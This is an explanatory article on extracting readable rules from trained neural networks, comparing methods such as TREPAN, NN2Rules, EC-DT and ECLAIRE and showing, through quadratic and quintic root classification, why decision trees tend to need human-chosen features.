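# Extracting explicit rules from trained neural networks, and why it tends to need human-made features

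## What does it mean to extract a rule from a neural network?

Rule extraction means turning a trained neural network into explicit rules, which are short symbolic or if-then statements that a person can read, apply and check without the network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and dates the first method to 1988. Research was active for about a decade and then slowed. Interest has returned as neural networks have spread into fields such as healthcare and finance, where people want to know the reasons for a network's answers.

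People try to extract rules from neural networks because, on many problems, networks predict better than methods people can understand. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) gives two reasons for doing so. Users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions in order to trust it. A system may also find relationships in the data that nobody had noticed, which people can examine only if its output is in a form they can read. The second goal has proved harder to achieve. A network can often predict well from raw numbers, but attempts to write down what it learned tend to succeed only after a person has supplied the right quantities to express the rules in.

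### Networks, trees and features

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into a prediction through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights and biases by repeatedly comparing the network's predictions with the correct answers and adjusting each weight and bias slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. Even a small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,481 weights and biases.

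The quadratic ax² + bx + c is a convenient example because the rule for whether its roots are real is already well known. The roots, the values of x at which the quadratic equals zero, are real exactly when the discriminant, b² − 4ac, is not negative. Three quadratics that differ only in c are enough to show a positive, a zero and a negative discriminant.

- x² − 4x + 3 has discriminant 16 − 12 = 4, and its roots are 1 and 3.
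- x² − 4x + 4 has discriminant 16 − 16 = 0, and its two roots coincide at 2.
- x² − 4x + 5 has discriminant 16 − 20 = −4, and it has no real roots.

A network can learn the task from thousands of triples (a, b, c), each labelled "real" or "not real", without being given a formula. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) trained networks this way in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* and measured 99.3% accuracy. But such a network consists of a few thousand weights, none of them labelled b² − 4ac. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) described the learned knowledge as "concealed in a large amount of connections" and called this an inherent defect of neural networks.

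A decision tree is much easier to read than a neural network. It consists of comparisons, each between one number and a threshold. The result of each comparison leads either to another comparison or to a leaf, which gives a prediction. Every path from the first comparison to a leaf is an if-then rule, such as "if c is above 4 and b is below 3, then not real". A training program builds the tree by looking for the comparisons that best separate the classes.

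The result then depends on which numbers the questions can use. The raw inputs, here a, b and c, are the numbers a model receives before anyone has combined them. A feature is a quantity that someone computes from the raw inputs and gives to the model as a separate column. A familiar example in medicine is body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Feature engineering means choosing and computing such quantities by hand, using knowledge of the subject.

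A decision tree can tell whether a quadratic has real roots with one test, whether the discriminant b² − 4ac is below zero, if the discriminant is one of its input columns. If the columns are only a, b and c, the tree is limited to tests such as whether c is above 4, and the right cut-off for c depends on a and b. For example, x² − 4x + 5 has no real roots, while x² − 5x + 5, with the same c, has two. When Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub gave a decision tree the ratio b²/ac, which is closely related to the discriminant, it classified every quadratic correctly from that column alone.

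### Copying a network, and scoring the copy

The usual way to turn a network into a decision tree is distillation, which *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it well. Engineers often distil to reduce computing costs, and the simpler model may then be a smaller network that is no easier to read. Distillation counts as rule extraction when a person can read the simpler model, such as a small tree or a list of if-then rules.

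The simplest version of the procedure is to run the trained network on a set of inputs, record its predictions, and train a decision tree on those predictions instead of the true answers. The tree learns to imitate the network, including its mistakes. One advantage over training a tree on the original data is that the network can label any number of new inputs.

Two scores describe the result. Write h(x) for the true answer on input x, N(x) for the network's prediction and R(x) for the prediction of the extracted rule. Then, in Zhou's definitions,

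fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

where Pr is the proportion of test inputs on which the two differ. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule agrees with the network, whether or not the network is right. Accuracy is the share on which the rule is right.

Both scores can mislead when one class is rare. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example of a classifier that always answers "negative" when 95% of cases are negative. It scores 95% accuracy but never finds a positive case. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class, which gives every class equal weight regardless of its size (*Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, 2020). The always-negative classifier then scores 50%, the average of 100% and 0%. With three classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores a third.

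Fidelity and balanced accuracy can differ widely. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 quadratics have real roots and 50 do not, and a network and a tree distilled from it perform as follows.

| | Real roots (950) | No real roots (50) | Share of all 1,000 | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 950 | 45 | 99.5% | 95% |
| Tree correct | 950 | 10 | 96.0% | 60% |
| Tree agrees with network | 950 | 15 | 96.5% | 65% |

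The extraction is less successful than the tree's fidelity of 96.5% suggests. The tree's balanced accuracy is only 60%, because it misses 40 of the 50 quadratics without real roots. Nearly all of its agreement with the network comes from the common class. In the rare class they agree on only 15 cases, ten that both classify correctly and five that both get wrong. A "tree" with no questions, which answered "real" every time, would agree with this network on 955 of the 1,000 quadratics.

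*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one remedy, computing fidelity separately for each class. In this case, that gives 100% agreement on the common class and 30% on the rare one. Many papers still report only overall fidelity, and a high figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each class is.

### Three demands on a rule

Someone who asks for "the rule the network has learned" usually wants a rule that agrees with the network, is true of the world, and is short enough to read. People often fail to distinguish these requirements, but a rule can meet any one of them while failing the others.

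An extracted rule cannot both match the network and be correct on a case the network gets wrong. Suppose the network classifies x² − 4x + 4.01 as having real roots, although its discriminant is −0.04. Repeating this mistake in an extracted rule raises the rule's fidelity but lowers its accuracy, and correcting it does the opposite. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and pointed out that a rule with 100% fidelity cannot be more accurate than the network it came from. The discriminant rule is always correct about quadratics, so it would agree with a 99.3% accurate network on only 99.3% of cases.

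A model fitted to copy a network can predict real outcomes less accurately than a model trained without the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. He measured fit by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. The linear copy scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78 against the real costs, and the network scored 0.87. The copy therefore captured most of what the network did but lost its accuracy advantage over the ordinary linear model. This result comes from one network and one dataset, so it shows that such a loss can occur but not how often.

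Zhou resolved the dilemma by asking what the rule is for. Someone who uses the network only as a tool for finding an accurate, readable rule should judge the result by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to know how a particular network behaves should judge by fidelity, and should not welcome a rule that is more accurate than the network, because such a rule misdescribes the network. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make much the same distinction in *Interpretable machine learning*, between predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data) and descriptive accuracy (how well the explanation fits the model). They note that descriptive accuracy can matter more to someone auditing a model for fairness. By Zhou's criterion, a mathematician hoping to get a theorem from a network should judge the extracted rule by its accuracy.

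Rules can have perfect fidelity to a network and still be unreadable. Writing out all 4,481 weights of the small network, with instructions for the arithmetic, would reproduce it exactly, but no one could use the result. Practical methods face a milder form of this problem. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose full list of rules always agrees with the network, because the list is a complete decomposition of it. Keeping only a subset of the rules makes the list easier to understand but loses some fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this tradeoff as a general one, in which simplified models that follow the original closely often grow until they are hard to read. Current methods therefore tend to aim explicitly for brevity. *NeuroRule* (2026), for example, evolves sets of logical rules to imitate a network, with conciseness as a second objective.

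A larger set of rules doesn't necessarily match the network more closely. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compared two extraction methods, which build their rules from different vocabularies, on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On Cora, a standard dataset, one method agreed with the network on 90.7% of cases using 77 rules, and the other agreed on 78.6% using 318.

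The usual measures of readability leave out vocabulary. Researchers count rules and the conditions in each rule, or the questions in a tree. Craven and Shavlik counted questions and symbols because, they admitted, comprehensibility itself is hard to measure. These counts treat "D is below zero" as one condition whether D stands for b² − 4ac or for an expression that fills a page. A rule's length therefore depends on which quantities it may mention, and someone must have chosen those quantities and know what they mean.

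### What the person adds

The discriminant can be computed from a, b and c, so adding it as a column gives the model no new information about any particular quadratic. But the three coefficients can be combined in endlessly many ways (ab + c, a² − bc, b³/ac and so on), and the person who adds the discriminant has chosen the combination on which a single threshold separates the two classes. The tree then only has to find that threshold, which is zero.

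The network works without the column, so it must do something with a, b and c that serves nearly as well. There are two possible reasons nobody can simply read off what it does. It may compute something like the discriminant, but spread over many units in a form that a tree trained on its outputs can't recover. Or it may compute no such quantity and follow the boundary between the classes piece by piece, wherever the training examples happened to fall. In that case the network contains no formula to read, and whoever supplies the feature also supplies the main part of the rule. Boix-Adserà argues that one should not expect to distil an arbitrary network into something simple, and that success must depend on some structure in its trained weights. Experiments are needed to determine which possibility holds and whether a machine could choose the feature instead of a person.

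## How do rule-extraction algorithms work, and how good are their rules?

Rule-extraction methods differ mainly in how much of the network they examine. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a classification that later surveys have largely followed.

- Pedagogical methods use the network as a black box. They fit rules to its predictions, and distilling it into a decision tree is the simplest example.
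- Decompositional methods work from the weights and biases. They describe each unit's behaviour as a set of rules, then join these into longer rules that run from the inputs to the prediction.
- Eclectic methods combine both approaches. They use some information from inside the network to guide the search for rules about its inputs and outputs.

Pedagogical methods work on any model because they use only its outputs, but their rules are guesses about how the network behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Decompositional methods can avoid this guessing, but they require a much larger search. Suppose a hidden unit has three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, with weights 3, 2 and 2, and switches on when the total exceeds 4. A and B give 5, as do A and C, but B and C give only 4. The rules "A and B" and "A and C" therefore describe exactly when the unit switches on. Early decompositional methods found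 such rules by trying sets of inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has up to 2ⁿ sets to try, which is over a million for 20 inputs.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, the pedagogical algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, deals with a weakness of ordinary tree-building programs. Each test in a tree divides the training examples between its branches, so the program has to choose the lower tests from very few examples. In a dataset of 303 patients, splitting each group in half four times leaves about 19 patients in each branch. TREPAN generates more inputs and has the network, which Craven and Shavlik call an "oracle" in this role, label them. The algorithm has five steps and repeats steps 2 to 5 until the tree is finished.

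1. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's predictions. The tree begins as a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a new test could raise fidelity most. A leaf's score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity covers those inputs alone. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.
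3. It collects enough examples to choose a good test. If fewer than a set minimum of training examples reach the leaf (1,000 in the experiments), TREPAN generates more. It draws a value for each column from that column's distribution in the training data, makes sure that the new input satisfies every test on the way to the leaf, and labels it with the network.
4. It finds the best test on a single column, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result may be an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions hold. "At least 2 of a, b and c" is an example. Each time TREPAN adds a condition, it either leaves m as it was or raises it by one.
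5. It checks whether each new branch needs further tests. A branch becomes a leaf when TREPAN is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. The whole tree also has a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

When TREPAN generates inputs, it draws each column separately and loses the correlations between columns. A generated patient may therefore combine an age and a heart rate that no real patient would have. The tree can then use some of its 15 tests on cases that never arise.

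Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the data.

| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
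|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On all four problems, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree built from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The gain was almost 11 points on heart disease and between one and about three points on the other three. On promoters, the extracted tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, so it must have been right in some cases where the network was wrong.

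Counting tests makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. When Craven and Shavlik counted each condition separately, TREPAN's protein-coding tree was still much shorter than C4.5's, with 36 conditions against 155. The other three TREPAN trees were longer than their C4.5 counterparts, some only slightly. The promoter tree had about 24 conditions against 11.

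These results made a good case for extraction on problems where the columns already suited short rules. Much can depend on one column. Craven and Shavlik deleted the column for one vote, on freezing physicians' fees, from the voting data because the problem was too easy with it.

### NN2Rules: an exact list of rules

TREPAN's trees only approximate the network, but a decompositional method can reproduce it exactly. *NN2Rules* does this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the rest of the network's calculation is a single weighted sum. An exact description therefore only has to list the possible patterns, state which inputs produce each one, and work out the prediction.

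Lal and Mithal, who developed *NN2Rules*, illustrate the idea with a network that has two hidden units and predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big).

- The first adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.
- The second adds 3 for red or 2 for yellow, then 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.

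The output unit adds the two results and subtracts 1. The prediction is "ripe" if the final total is not negative.

| Tomato | Total in first unit | Total in second unit | Outputs after ReLU | Final total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | ripe |
| Red, small | 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 | 3 + 2 − 5 = 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| Yellow, medium or big | 1 + 2 − 5 = −2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 | not ripe |
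| Yellow, small | 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 | 0 and 0 | −1 | not ripe |

Two units could form four patterns, but only two occur here. Both units are on when the tomato is red and not small, and both are off otherwise. "Red and medium" and "red and big" lead to the same prediction, so they merge into one rule: if the tomato is red and not small, it is ripe. This rule matches the network on every possible input.

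Listing every pattern soon becomes impractical, since nine hidden units already allow 512. NN2Rules instead works through the network one layer at a time. For each unit in the first layer, it finds partial descriptions that determine whether the unit is on. For example, "yellow" is enough to switch off the first tomato unit, whatever the size. It then combines the descriptions for all the units in the layer, drops contradictory combinations such as "red and yellow", and does the same for the next layer.

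The search considers the columns in a fixed order, which makes it fast but splits some rules into several narrower ones. The method accepts only categories, so Lal and Mithal cut each numerical column into three ranges before training. The rules are exact for the resulting network, which takes those ranges as input instead of the original numbers.

The NN2Rules paper tests its algorithm on four public datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. For the Adult Income dataset, the task is to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The other datasets cover contraceptive use in Indonesia, admission to nursery school, and whether a car is acceptable to a buyer. The method labelled TREPAN is a simplified version that generates no new inputs, so the comparison doesn't measure what the 1995 algorithm can do. The short list includes only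 the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Accuracy | Tree trained on data | Simplified TREPAN | Network and full rule list | Short rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Contraception | 0.610 | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Nursery | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Cars | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.942 |

The network beat an ordinary tree by only about one point on Adult Income and Nursery and by about three to four points on the other two. Benchmarks like these are a weak test of whether extraction can recover a hard rule, because a tree trained directly on the columns does nearly as well as the network. On Contraception, the simplified TREPAN tree and the short list were both slightly more accurate than the network they were extracted from.

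The lists differ far more in length than in accuracy. The last column below gives the length of a crude alternative, a list with one rule for each distinct positive case in the training data.

| Number of rules for a positive prediction | Full list | Short list | Memorised training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 1,793 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 344 |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 6,663 |
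| Cars | 182 | 163 | 414 |

For Adult Income, the exact list is seven times as long as the list of memorised cases. It also covers inputs that never appeared in training, but nobody could understand how the network predicts income by reading 12,802 rules. The short list agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases, so most of those 12,802 rules describe behaviour that rarely matters. An exact list can also be shorter than the list of cases, as with Nursery, where 280 rules replace 6,663 cases.

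Exact rules are most useful for studying a network's mistakes. On Cars, the simplified TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of those the network got wrong, so someone debugging the network would learn little about its errors from the tree. The short list agreed with the network on 53.8% of the same mistakes, and the full list on 100%, by construction.

### Exact trees made of weighted sums

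Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, describe an exact conversion that leaves numerical inputs as they are. Their method, EC-DT, turns every hidden unit into a decision-tree test of whether the unit's total is above zero. Each path through the tree corresponds to one pattern of on and off units. Because the active units only form weighted sums, every test can be written as a comparison between a weighted sum of the original inputs and a constant. Such a tree is called multivariate because one test can involve several inputs.

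The tree preserves every output of the network, but its rules are hard to read. One of the datasets asks whether a patch of an image shows human skin, given its blue, green and red values (B, G and R) on a scale from 0 to 255. A rule from an ordinary tree that imitates the network's outputs has three conditions: B above 92, G at most 157 and R above 231. A rule from EC-DT for the same problem has eleven, and the first is

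−0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23

The other ten inequalities look much the same with different numbers. The rule has eleven in total, one for each of the network's ten hidden units and one for its output unit. For the quadratic classifier described earlier, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, a single rule would contain 129 inequalities before simplification. Nguyen and colleagues concede that such rules are less interpretable. They suggest drawing the region that a rule covers on a colour chart, which works for three colour values but has no obvious equivalent for thirty columns.

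They also tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the label is 1 when x₁² + x₂² is at least 5, so the point lies on or outside a circle. They placed all the points close to the circle to make the task harder. The table gives averages over 100 networks with two hidden layers of five units. C-Net is an eclectic method that trains a tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer and uses the network's weights to rewrite the tree's tests in terms of the inputs.

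| | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 93.8% | | |
| Ordinary tree trained on the network's outputs | 91.3% | 38.7 | 1.9 |
| C-Net | 92.0% | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| EC-DT | 93.8% | 13.4 | 11.0 |

An ordinary tree trained directly on the data scored 91.9%, so distilling the network into a tree of the same kind brought no benefit. EC-DT kept the network's full accuracy but needed about 13 rules with 11 weighted sums each. None of the extracted trees contains the true rule, which fits on one line. The ordinary tree approximates the circle with horizontal and vertical lines, and EC-DT uses sloping ones. The EC-DT tree still describes the network correctly, because a ReLU network's boundary between the classes is made of straight pieces.

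Using weighted sums helps on some real data. On a small benchmark called balance, the networks averaged 95.1%, ordinary trees imitating them averaged 78.0%, and C-Net reached 92.3%. But extracted rules can also be less accurate than a simple model trained directly on the data. On the skin data, an ordinary tree trained on the examples scored 99.9%, while the networks averaged 94.4% and the ordinary trees distilled from them averaged 86.8%. For anyone who wants an accurate rule, it therefore makes sense to train a simple model on the data first and check whether the network improves on it.

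### Deeper networks and recent methods

Networks with several hidden layers are harder for methods that replace one condition at a time. DeepRED and REM-D, two decompositional methods, first fit a tree to the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 4 is above 0.3 and unit 7 is below 0.1, then class 1". They then replace each condition with rules about the previous layer, and repeat this until they reach the inputs. If a rule has four conditions and each has five possible replacements, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

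*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this growth by replacing a whole rule at once. Its method, ECLAIRE, first fits rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer's outputs. For each rule, it marks which training examples satisfy the entire "if" part, then trains a tree to predict the mark from the original input columns. The paths through that tree become the final rules. When several rules apply to the same input, ECLAIRE takes a vote among them.

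ECLAIRE's running time grows at most with the cube of the number of training examples and in proportion to the number of layers, whereas that of DeepRED and REM-D grows exponentially. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that ECLAIRE produced more accurate and more readable rule sets than those two methods on tasks from breast cancer prognosis to particle physics.

ECLAIRE uses the network's hidden units to extract rules, but each condition in the final rules compares a single input column with a threshold. If a hidden unit tracked a useful combination of columns, ECLAIRE would have to approximate that combination with thresholds on the separate columns. Writing the rules in terms of hidden units would avoid this approximation, but someone would have to work out what each unit means.

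Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden units as intermediate steps. Their system translates a network into a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can run, with separate rules for each layer. They demonstrate it on exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. In the program for a small trained network, the answer is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, which happens if a certain unit in the first layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. That first-layer unit is at most 0.223 when both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 when both are 1. Combining these rules gives the correct rule that the answer is 0 when the inputs are equal.

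Trieu and Son then ran two larger tests with artificial data. The first dataset has 1,000 examples, each with ten columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. The label is the XOR of the first two columns after rounding them to 0 or 1, and the other eight columns are irrelevant. The second dataset applies XOR to three columns. As a baseline, they trained a decision tree on the data with Weka, a standard software package.

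| Accuracy | Tree trained on data | Networks | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two columns | 84.4% | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% |
| XOR of three columns | 52.3% | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% |

Extraction clearly helped here. The tree trained on three-column XOR did little better than chance, while the rules taken from the network were right more than 80% of the time. Unlike the circle, XOR can be stated exactly with thresholds. For two columns, four rules about whether each is above 0.5 are enough. Ordinary tree-building programs have trouble with XOR because neither column predicts anything by itself, so no first test looks useful. The network helped to find a rule that thresholds could already express. Even so, the extracted rules were eight to ten percentage points less accurate than the networks on three columns, where eight short rules would have been perfect.

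The comparison with ECLAIRE is less conclusive. On the two-column problem, Trieu and Son's best accuracy was 94%, using networks with one hidden layer, and they quote 91.8% for ECLAIRE, using a network with three. When they ran ECLAIRE themselves on one network design, its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% depending on how they divided the data.

They also define fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, which is a poor measure of whether the two agree on individual cases. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 cases can still disagree on 20 of them. The program grows in proportion to the network, and they acknowledge that people may find it hard to inspect. However, by counting how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules, they were able to cut one network from 128 hidden units to 10 with no loss of accuracy.

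Simpler pedagogical extraction also remains in use. *From MLPs to Logic*, which Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a system that trains an ordinary decision tree to imitate a network, turns the tree's paths into logical rules and removes the rules that contribute least. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 columns, the network's accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for all 14 extracted rules and 0.92 for a selection of four. On a diabetes dataset, the network scored 0.77, all 31 rules scored 0.72 and a selection of eight scored 0.73.

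Four rules with between one and four conditions each are short enough for a doctor to check. They are short partly because people designed the input features before any network was trained on them. The columns in the breast cancer data are measurements of cell nuclei, such as area, texture and concavity, which researchers designed for diagnosing tumours from images. In the diabetes data, the most influential rule for predicting that someone is healthy combines blood pressure, general health and body mass index. If the dataset had listed height and weight separately, a rule made of thresholds could not have expressed the body mass index condition in one step.

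### What the rules can mention

These methods differ in how much of the network they use, but they all build rules by applying a small set of operations to the input columns.

| Method | What one condition can be | How conditions combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distilled tree | one column against a threshold | and |
| TREPAN | one column against a threshold | and, at least m of n |
| NN2Rules | one column in a given category or range | and |
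| EC-DT and C-Net | a weighted sum of columns against a constant | and |
| ECLAIRE | one column against a threshold | and, then a vote between rules |
| xDNN(ASP) | one column against a threshold | and, not, chains of rules through hidden units |

Every method can also express "or", because several rules can lead to the same prediction. With enough rules, any of the methods can follow a curved boundary as closely as needed, though NN2Rules also needs narrow enough ranges. But the larger set of rules is no more informative about the curve.

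None of the operations in the table multiplies a column by itself or by another column. So if the inputs are only a, b and c, none of these methods can express the discriminant of a quadratic, b² − 4ac, even if the network is accurate and they copy it faithfully.

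## Why does a decision tree fail on raw inputs when the true rule is one line long?

A decision tree given only a polynomial's coefficients compares one coefficient with a threshold in each test. It can therefore only divide the input space into boxes, and it needs many boxes to approximate a slanted or curved boundary. The programs that build trees also choose one test at a time, so they can miss a small, accurate tree even when one exists. A better program could find small trees that these programs miss, but its trees would still be limited to boxes.

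### Covering a curve with boxes

Each quadratic x² + bx + c with b between 0 and 2 and c between 0 and 1 can be plotted as a point (b, c) in a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. Its roots are real when b² − 4c is at least zero, or equivalently when c is at most b²/4. The boundary between the classes is the parabola c = b²/4, which climbs from the bottom left corner of the rectangle to the top right. The points on or below it make up a third of the rectangle.

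A tree can approximate the parabola with a staircase. It divides the rectangle into k vertical strips of equal width and compares c with one threshold in each strip. The best threshold is the height of the parabola at the middle of the strip. To the left of the middle, the tree classifies some quadratics as having real roots when they don't, and to the right it misses some that do.

In a strip of width w centered at b = m, the misclassified area is mw²/8. The centers average 1 and w is 2/k, so the total misclassified area across the k strips is k × (2/k)²/8 = 1/(2k). The rectangle has an area of 2, so the misclassified fraction is 1/(4k).

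| Strips | Leaves | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

A decision tree needs at least 50 leaves to produce the 25-strip staircase. The staircase has 25 horizontal edges and 24 vertical ones, all on different lines, so each edge needs its own test, and a tree with 49 tests has 50 leaves. Making the strips narrower where the parabola is steeper saves only about a tenth of the leaves.

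With b² − 4c as a column, the tree needs only one test, which also works outside the rectangle. For example, x² + 10x + 20 has real roots because b² − 4c = 100 − 80 = 20, which is positive. The 25-strip tree puts this quadratic in the last strip, where the threshold for c is 0.96, and wrongly classifies its roots as "not real".

### More inputs, many more boxes

Suppose there are d inputs and the cut-off for the last one depends on all the others. The tree has to divide each of the other d − 1 inputs into k parts, which makes kᵈ⁻¹ cells, and each cell needs its own threshold. If the boundary is smooth, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so the number of leaves needed to reach an error of e grows roughly as e⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾. Halving the error doubles the number of leaves when there are two inputs and multiplies it by 16 when there are five.

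The next table is calculated by assuming that the error is 1/(4k), as it was for the parabola. A steeper or more folded boundary would need more leaves and a gentler one would need fewer, but the number of leaves would grow similarly from left to right.

| Inputs | Leaves for 10% error | Leaves for 5% error | Leaves for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | about 13 | 50 | 1,250 |
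| 5 | about 78 | 1,250 | about 781,000 |

A monic quintic, a degree-five polynomial whose x⁵ coefficient is 1, has five coefficients that can vary. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub generated 40,000 quintics with coefficients between −10 and 10 and trained on 32,000 of them at a time. The 1% tree in the table would have about 24 leaves for every training example.

A set of 32,000 examples covers five dimensions thinly. On an even grid with about one example per cell, each coefficient gets only eight steps (8⁵ = 32,768), each 2.5 wide. Changes smaller than that can alter the answer. For example, x⁵ − 5x + 3 has three real roots, while x⁵ − 5x + 5 has one. The cut-off for the constant term also depends on the other coefficients, as it does for quadratics. With −5x in the middle, the constant term has to be between −4 and 4 for three real roots, but with −10x the limits are about −9.5 and 9.5.

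Distillation relieves the shortage of examples but does nothing to reduce the number of leaves.

The number of boxes needed doesn't fully explain why trees do so badly on quintics. According to the table, 1,250 leaves could bring the error down to 5%, and 32,000 examples would put about 26 in each leaf. Yet Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's tree reached a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the quintic boundary, and part from the scoring. If a class takes up 2% of the space, a tree that is wrong on 1% of the space can misclassify half of that class, which lowers balanced accuracy far more than overall accuracy. The program that builds the tree may also contribute.

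### Choosing one test at a time

Most tree-building programs are greedy. They pick the test that best separates the classes immediately, divide the examples between its branches, and repeat this in each branch without revising earlier choices.

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, describes the measure used by his program ID3. If a group contains p positive and n negative examples, the information still needed to classify one of them is

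I(p, n) = −(p/(p + n)) log₂(p/(p + n)) − (n/(p + n)) log₂(n/(p + n))

The entropy I of a group is 1 bit when the two classes are evenly mixed and 0 when only one is present. The gain from a test is I for the whole group minus the average of I over the branches, weighted by branch size.

Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, which gives an entropy of 0.940 bits. Splitting them by outlook (sunny, overcast or rain) reduces the average entropy to 0.694 bits, a gain of 0.246. The gain is 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 tests outlook first.

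The gain measure fails on some very simple rules. Let x and y each be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and call a point positive when xy is above zero. A tree with three tests can classify every point correctly by checking whether x is above zero, then whether y is above zero in each branch. But whatever the value of x, y is equally likely to be positive or negative, so any test on x leaves both branches half positive and half negative. The same is true of any test on y. Every possible first test therefore has zero gain, including the test of whether x is above zero.

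In a real sample the gains are not exactly zero, so chance determines which test the program picks. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) proves that the first greedy test is random for a dataset based on exclusive or, which is the same problem with 0 and 1 in place of the signs. A greedy tree two tests deep nearly always makes errors on this dataset, but a tree of the same depth makes none if its first test is forced to be at one half.

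Irrelevant columns can make the tree much larger. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) describes a rule that a tree with four leaves can express exactly, but for which a greedy program may build a tree whose size grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of columns, before it does better than guessing. With 20 columns, 2ⁿ is about a million. Switching from Quinlan's measure to another in the same family doesn't help, because they all depend on the mix of classes in each branch, and that mix doesn't change.

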